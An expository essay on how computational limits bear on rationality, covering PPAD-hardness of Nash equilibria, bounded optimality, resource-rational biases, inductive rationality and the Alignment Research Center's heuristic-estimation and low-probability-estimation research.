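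NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium. Satisfiability is hard partly because a solution may not exist, whereas a game always has an equilibrium. Papadimitriou therefore introduced another class, PPAD. Goldberg's *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes it as a class of problems whose solutions must exist because of a specific combinatorial principle.

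The principle concerns a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. If we start at a junction with a street out but none in, we can never return to a junction we have passed, so we must reach a dead end. Suppose that each junction has a 100-bit label and that a short program gives the next and previous junctions. A dead end still exists, but the route to it may pass through most of the roughly $10^{30}$ junctions. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding such an end, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest of these.

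In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium to a chosen precision is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. They used approximate equilibria to avoid irrational numbers. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players, which surprised specialists.

The proof first turns the street network into a continuous function on a cube, whose approximate fixed points occur only at the ends of routes. It then builds a game that computes this function. Each player can stop or go, and her probability of going represents a number. To multiply the numbers $X$ and $Y$ of two players, we add two more players, $w$ and $z$, and let $Z$ be the probability that $z$ goes. On average, $w$ earns $XY$ dollars for stopping and $Z$ dollars for going, while $z$ earns money by doing the opposite of $w$. If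 $Z$ were greater than $XY$, $w$ would go, so $z$ would stop and $Z$ would be 0. If $Z$ were less than $XY$, $w$ would stop, so $z$ would go and $Z$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $Z = XY$ in every equilibrium. Similar groups of players add and compare numbers, and a final step compresses the game into one with three players.

If the players of every game soon reached an equilibrium by a process that a computer could simulate efficiently, simulating them would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, though they are a little less confident than they are that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. So there are probably games in which players would take too long to reach an equilibrium for it to be a sensible prediction of their behavior. The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the argument by saying that a market can't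 reach an equilibrium that your laptop can't compute.

The result also bears on the cost of logical induction, because setting prices each day involves a similar search. Let $F$ be any continuous rule that maps the cube of possible prices into itself, and suppose that the firm of traders orders $F_i(p) - p_i$ shares of sentence $i$ at prices $p$. In the worst case for the market, the firm gains at least

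$$\sum_i \bigl(F_i(p) - p_i\bigr)^2,$$

so any prices that keep its gain close to zero must be close to a fixed point of $F$. A method that quickly found suitable prices for every possible set of orders would therefore find Brouwer fixed points quickly, and that problem is PPAD-complete. The orders that actually arise in the algorithm might be easier to handle, but this is a reason to doubt that a cleverer search would make it practical.

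### Defending or replacing Nash equilibrium

One reply is that the games in the hardness proof are artificial. Linear programming finds equilibria in polynomial time for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as penalty kicks. The theorem doesn't show which real markets are hard, so an economist who has seen people settle into an equilibrium in one kind of market can still predict one there.

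Players might also get close enough to an equilibrium for practical purposes. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we require only that no player could gain more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. For two players with $n$ options each, an algorithm from 2003 finds such an approximate equilibrium in roughly $n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ steps, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein showed that, for a small enough $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can do much better, assuming PPAD problems take exponential time. So tolerating small errors helps, but probably doesn't make the problem easy.

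Equilibrium also serves as a test of stability, whether or not players can find one. An economist can check whether anyone would gain by departing from a proposed arrangement, which is easy when the table of payoffs is small enough to write down. For this use, it matters much less that finding an equilibrium from scratch is hard.

Another option is to predict something easier to compute. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium, in which players can respond to a shared signal. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If only one goes, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 5. If both go, each loses 10, and if both stop, neither gains or loses. A traffic light shows green to one of them at random and red to the other. Neither driver has a reason to disobey if the other obeys, because the driver at the red light would lose 10 instead of 5 by going, and the driver at the green light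 would gain nothing instead of 1 by stopping.

These conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of each player's action, and the conditions are no longer linear.

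Simple learning rules also approach correlated equilibrium. Under a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player looks back at all the times she took her current action and calculates how much more she would have earned by taking a different one. The more she would have earned, the more likely she is to switch. If everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria, and nobody has to know anyone else's payoffs. Related rules guarantee a limit on what a player could still gain after a given number of rounds, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves that limit.

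By contrast, Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that if each player knows only her own payoffs, the amount of information that players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their proof does not rely on any unproved assumption about PPAD. The drawback of correlated equilibrium is its weaker predictions. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one, and there are usually many others, so we may learn only that behaviour will end up somewhere in a large set.

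### What a limited reasoner ought to believe

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, it seems that nobody ought to be logically omniscient, and that someone who sells a ticket on an uncomputed digit of pi for 10 cents has done nothing wrong.

Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends norms of belief that no human can satisfy. She argues that what someone ought to do is the best possibility open to her, and that what counts as open depends on what we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true under the same library rules. Ideal norms of belief hold none of our mental limits fixed, while everyday judgments hold some fixed. So a person ought never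 to lose any of her evidence, but given that she has forgotten some, her beliefs ought to fit what she remembers.

This explains how an ideal norm can apply to someone who can't satisfy it, but not why anyone should study it. Carr argues that only ideal norms are free of convention and arbitrary choice. She imagines someone who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. Carr, building on work by Sinan Dogramaci, thinks this is because people learn from one another and need a shared set of inference rules small enough for everyone to handle. Many sets would work equally well, so the choice among them is a convention.

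The choice of which limits to hold fixed is also partly arbitrary. We excuse people for failing to see remote theorems but not for overestimating how well they drive, although both failings are common and can be reduced with effort. The logical induction criterion involves such a choice, because limiting traders to polynomial time is a convention. The criterion is not a purely ideal norm by Carr's test, even though no physical reasoner could carry out the paper's procedure for meeting it.

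David Thorstad's book *Inquiry under bounds* (2024) starts from human limits. According to the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), Thorstad opposes a "Standard Picture" on which rationality consists entirely of requirements such as consistency and coherence. He evaluates how people inquire more than the beliefs they end up with, and he judges an inquiry by its consequences. Accuracy counts in its favour, and effort counts against it because people could have put that effort into something else. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), he bases the relevance of limited abilities directly on the principle that "ought" implies "can". He also defends simple rules of thumb, which take little effort, are within people's abilities, and sometimes beat complicated methods that fit past data too closely.

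Carr and Thorstad disagree less than this suggests. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad answers the charge that theories like his depend too much on context and convention, but Thorstad (2023) also makes clear that he isn't arguing against the need for ideal epistemology. His approach draws on cognitive science, which offers one way to make the choice of limits less arbitrary. Psychologists can measure how much a person can remember or calculate in ten minutes without relying on how anyone uses the word "rational". But someone still has to decide which of the measured failings to excuse and which to count as faults.

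In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Z Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's focus on consequences makes his theory so demanding that it undermines his attempt to show that apparently biased inquiry is often rational. The worry seems reasonable, since finding the best way to investigate a question can be harder than answering it. Alexandra Peláez, also in the symposium, points out that someone looking into a conspiracy theory can weigh the evidence well or badly, even though the inquiry may be a waste of time. Thorstad replied that he could accept much of this, because a standard for good inquiry doesn't determine what it is rational for someone to do.

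*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* challenges Carr's claim that only ideal norms are robust. The 2026 paper argues that philosophers who want robust norms must confirm that the central results about idealised reasoners also hold in other settings. It also argues that capturing the fundamental nature of these norms requires the kind of framework non-ideal epistemology provides. The rule against Dutch books, for example, carries over badly because it doesn't help a limited reasoner price a bet about pi.

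Carr's library example also shows that an unreachable norm can offer little advice. Someone with an overdue book needs the rule about fines, which she can't work out from the rule about due dates. Carr accepts that ideal rules determine only the top of the ranking and that getting closer to them isn't always an improvement, so her defence supports ideals better as a theory of perfect belief than as guidance. The logical induction criterion is even less suitable as grounds for blame, because no finite record of prices can violate it.

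### Learning without new facts

Discovering that an ideal is intractable is sometimes useful in itself. In *Fact-Free Learning* (2005), Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues use such a result to explain how people can learn from an argument that contains no new information. In their example, which treats Russia as a democracy, Ann worries that Russia might start a war against a Western country. When Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies, she can think of hardly any, apart from colonial wars, and becomes less worried. Bob has only drawn her attention to a pattern in what she already knew.

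In the standard Bayesian model, a perfect reasoner never changes her mind without new information. Aragones and colleagues instead ask how hard it is to find patterns in a known set of data. Their main case is linear regression, which predicts one variable from a weighted sum of others. They measure accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation the prediction accounts for, and simplicity by the number of variables used. Choosing the best 13 variables out of 100 by trying every combination means running about $7 \times 10^{15}$ regressions, which would take more than 22 years at 10 million a second.

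They prove that for any fixed level of accuracy above zero, deciding whether some set of $k$ variables reaches it is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The proof encodes the exact cover puzzle, in which you are given a list of subsets of a collection and must choose subsets that together contain every item exactly once. For example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} exactly cover the items 1 to 4, but {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} don't, because 2 appears twice.

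To turn this into a regression, they make a row of data for each item and a variable for each subset, equal to 1 for the items in that subset and 0 for the rest. The value to predict is always 1. If the chosen subsets form an exact cover, their variables add up to 1 in every row, which is a perfect prediction. Each subset also gets a dummy variable and an extra row, in which only the subset's variable and its dummy equal 1. If there are $l$ subsets and the regression may use only $l$ variables, a perfect prediction must use exactly one variable from each pair, with a weight of 1. Every perfect prediction therefore corresponds to an exact cover. Some further rows adapt the argument to lower levels of accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *Accuracy vs. Simplicity* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2002), proves similar results for other kinds of pattern, including rules that some combination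 never occurs.

Such patterns are hard to find but easy to check once somebody points them out. This helps explain why Watson finds Sherlock Holmes's deductions obvious as soon as he hears them, and why people feel they "should have known" something they had no realistic way of finding. It also explains how two people with the same evidence can honestly disagree. If each improves her theory by changing one variable at a time, they may get stuck on different theories because they started with different ones.

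Aaronson's essay makes the related point that someone can know the facts that determine an answer without being able to work the answer out from them. When he wrote it, the largest known prime was $2^{43112609} - 1$. "The next prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, but we wouldn't say that anyone knew which number it was, because nobody had a fast enough method for producing its digits.

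But NP-completeness is only part of the explanation. Aragones and colleagues acknowledge that Ann probably missed the pattern because she had never thought of sorting wars by type of government, and no amount of computing power would have helped her without that idea. They also do not establish how hard it is to find a nearly optimal set of variables. The result also concerns the worst case, and in 2016 Dimitris Bertsimas, Angela King and Rahul Mazumder reported that modern optimisation software could find provably optimal sets of variables in minutes for problems with hundreds of candidates. So the theorem shows that no efficient method is likely to find every good pattern, but we would need to know more about a particular data set to say that a pattern in it was too hard to find.

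## Definitions that include the reasoner's limits

The logical induction criterion limits the traders' computing time but lets the reasoner take as long as she likes to set each day's prices. A more direct approach defines good reasoning as the best a particular reasoner could do with her time and memory. This approach starts with a specific machine or brain, whereas MIRI's researchers started with unlimited computing and hoped to add the limits later.

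### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a definition of this kind in 1995. They thought AI researchers had spent too long on programs that would find the right action eventually. A chess program of that sort chooses the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long to do it. They called an agent bounded optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better on average in its environment:

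$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average score of program $l$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$. The formula needs no separate penalty for slow computation. For example, a chess program that takes too long loses on time, which lowers its score.

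Some program always meets this definition, because a computer's memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do best. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory stores $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian said they weren't ready to identify it.

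They could find the best program for a simpler machine that reads the addresses on letters and must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose one reading program takes 2 seconds and is right 40% of the time, another takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. The quick program alone sorts 32% of the letters correctly, and the slow one alone sorts 40%. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 44%, because the machine can use the quick program's answer if the next letter arrives before the slow program finishes.

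In their simulation, Russell and Subramanian built sequences from 40 neural networks with different running times. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. About a trillion sequences are worth considering, but dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the best one in about a million steps.

They also defined a looser version, in which a program is good enough if it would match every rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. This lets one program serve for every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. For a deadline of $t$ seconds, the first program in the series with a limit of at least $t$ seconds has a limit of less than $2t$. All the runs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ seconds in total, so a machine four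 times as fast finishes them in time. A factor of four is small enough to be useful, but a program that needed a machine a trillion times as fast could also meet the definition.

### Biases as economies

Psychologists apply a similar definition to people. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) sets out the version that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths published in 2020 under the name of resource rationality. Among all the heuristics that a given brain can carry out, a person should use the one with the highest

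$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the time and effort}].$$

A definition that includes the reasoner's limits can make an apparent bias look sensible. Suppose someone estimates a number by starting from a figure she has just heard, which is 32 too high, and each round of further thought halves the remaining error. If she would accept an extra error of 3 to save the time one round takes, she should stop after three rounds, when she is still 4 too high, because a fourth would reduce the error by only 2. Her answer leans towards the figure she started from, but she has made the best use of her time.

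The unbounded ideal remains part of the method. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes resource-rational analysis in five steps, beginning with the optimum according to logic, Bayesian inference and expected utility. The theorist then adds penalties for thinking and limits on it, and needs evidence for both. If the penalty for a round of thought equaled that for an error of 9, the same person should stop after one round, while still 16 too high. A suitable penalty could justify stopping at any point, so the theory explains little unless somebody measures the penalty independently.

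### The regress

Subtracting a penalty for thinking creates a new problem, because working out how much to think also takes thought. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) calls deciding which computations to run rational metareasoning. A chess player with three minutes left would like to examine only the lines that will show her the best move, but she can't tell which lines those are until she has examined them. She could spend a minute choosing what to look at, but then she would have to decide whether that minute was worth it. Russell and Subramanian remark that choosing computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

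These definitions stop the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program includes its own rule for when to stop thinking, and the time it spends on that rule counts against its score. The agent just runs the program, but the theorist has to find it first, and that search is intractable. The number of candidates has 20 million digits, so searching through them is far more work than checking the $10^{120}$ continuations in Shannon's chess procedure.

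That move is harmless when the theorist can do the work once, in advance, on better equipment, and people then use the result many times. The designer of a mail sorter can spend a week on calculations that the machine could never do between letters. Similarly, in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), a computer uses dynamic programming or trial and error to search for decision strategies that people could use. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores both algorithms and people by the reward their plans earn minus the cost of planning, so they can be compared without knowing the optimum.

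The difficulty of finding the best method is a problem when the reasoner has to find it herself for a question she will meet only once. Knowing that some program would make the best use of her brain doesn't help a mathematician decide how confident to be in the Riemann hypothesis. The difficulty is also a problem for a psychologist who claims that people use the optimal heuristic, because evolution or experience would have had to find it. The same objection applies to predicting that players will reach a Nash equilibrium they have no efficient way to find.

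### Following hypotheses that keep their promises

One could instead require only that the reasoner improve with practice. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider an agent that can choose between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi is a 1. This is Savage's puzzle again, and they wanted a criterion under which an agent that can't calculate the digit should take the 60 cents.

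Their agent faces a long series of such choices. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each time and promises a reward. The criterion has two parts:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tried its recommendations often enough that the total shortfall, promises minus rewards, grows without limit.

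Suppose the agent chooses each day between a stated sum and a new digit ticket. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly that amount. It never falls short, so from some day on the agent's estimate must be at least the sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. If nobody can predict the digits with the agent's resources, the ticket pays 50 cents on average, so this hypothesis builds up no shortfall either. The same is true of a hypothesis that promises 49.9 cents. The agent's estimates therefore rise to at least 50 cents or the sum, whichever is more. The agent may not overestimate, so it must earn that much. It can do so only by almost always taking the sum when the sum is above 50 cents and the ticket when the sum is below 50 cents.

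An agent can also meet the criterion when an option's value depends on which option the agent chooses. Suppose option A pays 50 cents, and option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose A, it would also know that B was worth $1. It would then choose B, which would pay nothing. No agent can both know everything and choose optimally here. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 50 cents, because B has paid nothing every time it took B.

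Logical induction partly inspired the work of Oesterheld and his coauthors. An agent cannot simply maximise expected reward using a logical inductor's probabilities, because if it is sure it will refuse an option, it may have absurd beliefs about what would happen if it accepted. Oesterheld and his coauthors avoid this problem by making the agent try options.

### An auction, and what it costs

An agent can meet this criterion by running an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can bid again later. For example, hypothesis number $i$ might receive $1/(t\,i^2)$ dollars on day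 $t$.

The agent can never overestimate by more than the total of all allowances, which is less than $24 over the first million days. But the allowances are small for hypotheses far down the list. If hypothesis 1,000 needs 40 cents to outbid a rival, the number of days it takes to save that amount has more than 170,000 digits. Dividing by $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$ reduces the wait to about 40 billion days, but raises the limit on overestimates in the first million days to about $3,300.

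The agent, however, needs little computation each day. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to $g(t)$, the agent needs $g(t)$ times a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. It runs the hypotheses that are active so far and finds the highest bid, without searching for a fixed point. It needs some extra time for much the same reason that a logical inductor must be able to compute more than its traders. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would violate the criterion by never testing it.

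The agent needs little computation because it only has to produce a choice and one number each day, while a logical inductor has to assign probabilities to many connected sentences at once. The paper leaves open whether a version of its criterion could also imply the kind of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved, and whether anyone can use the theory to build better systems. According to the paper, no theory could determine in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. The agent learns to bet well on a series of similar questions, with no guarantee about any one of them. The criterion also doesn't specify how much computation a given task will need, a gap that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) finds in the theory of logical inductors too.

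In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that meet the criterion can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, including steady cooperation. The paper presents this as an attraction. But in its proof, each agent tests hypotheses that predict higher payoffs only in rounds when the other is punishing it, so the hypothesis that defecting earns more always fails. The criterion allows this because it requires agents to test their hypotheses but doesn't require the tests to be fair.

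### Presuming independence

Bounded optimality and the auction both leave open how a reasoner should weigh an argument that falls short of a proof. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, have tried to define this directly. They want a program that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and quickly returns a best guess.

The satisfiability puzzle shows the basic idea. A three-literal clause is a condition such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". It fails for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. How often will a random assignment satisfy ten such clauses? If we know nothing about how they are related, the natural guess is to multiply the probabilities:

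$$(7/8)^{10} \approx 26\%$$

We may then notice that two clauses can't fail together, because one contains $a$ and the other contains "not $a$". Both clauses hold with probability 6/8 instead of 49/64, so our estimate falls slightly, to 25.8%. If we notice that eight of the clauses are all the possible clauses on the same three variables, we know the answer is 0, because every assignment must break one of them.

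Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue that mathematicians reason this way all the time. For example, if we use the $1/\ln N$ estimate for primes and treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" as independent, we expect about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x + 2$ is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. Together with some smaller corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. But the original independence assumption, applied to $x$ and $x + 1$, predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Estimates of this kind always depend on the assumption that nobody has overlooked a connection between the statements treated as independent.

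Christiano and colleagues call a program that handles such arguments a heuristic estimator and list six properties it should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, it should estimate their product by multiplying its estimates of each. Two of the six properties are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

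Two simple candidates fail. The first collects all proven bounds on a quantity and guesses the midpoint. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing more about them. The midpoint estimate for each of the four combinations is 1/2, so the estimates add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination is true. The second candidate treats every step in a logic circuit as independent. In the paper's example, this gives 30/64, or about 47%, for the chance that a three-input circuit outputs 1. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the steps share an input.

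Even a perfect estimator's guess would sometimes become less accurate after it received a valid argument. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, we should guess 0 for their sum. A proof that $A = 1$ should move the guess to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved our guess further from it. Someone who chose which arguments to present could use this to mislead the estimator.

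A logical inductor doesn't do this. It would not automatically raise its price for the conjecture when shown the argument about twin primes, though it would come to trust such arguments after seeing many succeed. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies "deductive estimation," which rests on the same presumption.

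### Outrageous coincidences

An estimator can be accurate only if there are arguments that would correct its mistakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of pi's digits were 3s, there should be an explanation. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* stated a special case of this idea as a precise conjecture.

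It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of $3n$ bits. Call a circuit remarkable if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of that kind. If the circuit scrambles its inputs randomly, each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is about

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

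For $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. Remarkable circuits do exist, such as the one that flips every bit, but we can easily see why that one is remarkable.

The conjecture is that a polynomial-time program can check such explanations. For every remarkable circuit, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The program may wrongly accept a few circuits, which makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. If the program had to reject every unremarkable circuit, the two would be equivalent. Most computer scientists doubt NP = coNP, which claims that whenever a puzzle like satisfiability has no solution, a short proof shows this.

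An earlier version of the conjecture called a circuit remarkable if it always output 1. This version failed because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, and because a checker could do well without advice by trying a few inputs. The Alignment Research Center would revise the present version too if it had a loophole. If the conjecture is false for a deeper reason, its proposers say they might stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanations they want, and change direction. If it is true, they expect it to be unprovable from the usual axioms, since nobody could rule out that some circuit is remarkable by luck. A forum post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argues that with one further assumption the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself.

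### Beating random sampling

Since then the group has mostly worked on a more concrete goal. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes it as the conjecture that a "mechanistic" algorithm can use the structure of a problem to estimate anything random sampling can estimate, at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, states that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Roughly, it means that the algorithm may never rely on unexamined cases being similar to examined ones.

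That account illustrates the rule with the question of whether more numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we test 1,000 of them and 540 have an even number. Extrapolating from the sample gives even counts an estimated lead of 8 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator treats the untested numbers as balanced by default and counts only the 80 extra cases we found, so its estimated lead is less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

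Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the idea can work for simple neural networks with random weights. They estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve. For a single neuron that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with 0, a formula gives the exact average, which is about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random samples is typically off by about 0.006. For a whole network, their algorithm calculates the means and correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before. It can add higher-order corrections to improve accuracy, and it ignores any remaining dependence between neurons.

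For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of the new algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which matters to a group that hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen.

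Wu and colleagues prove their result only for a fixed number of layers and for neurons with a polynomial response, though their experiments used standard neurons. The more serious restriction is that the weights are random. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, so the estimator would need advice about it. According to the 2026 account, the Alignment Research Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

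Finding the advice could also bring the regress back. Under the no-coincidence conjecture, short explanations exist and a program can check them quickly, but the conjecture does not include a method for finding them. Cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could hide their structure in that way, the advice might exist but be infeasible to find. The group therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it appears.

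Demanding efficiency from the start has produced methods that people can run, but only for problems that someone could describe completely in advance, such as a list of address readers with known speeds or a network with random weights. The auction takes little computation and is much more general, but its guarantees hold only in the limit and nobody has yet shown a practical use for it. Even the Alignment Research Center's plan allows for a definition that nobody can run. To train a system towards good behaviour, the group would need a function that scores outcomes, and according to the 2026 account, that function can be "slow and impractical" as long as it is mathematically well defined.
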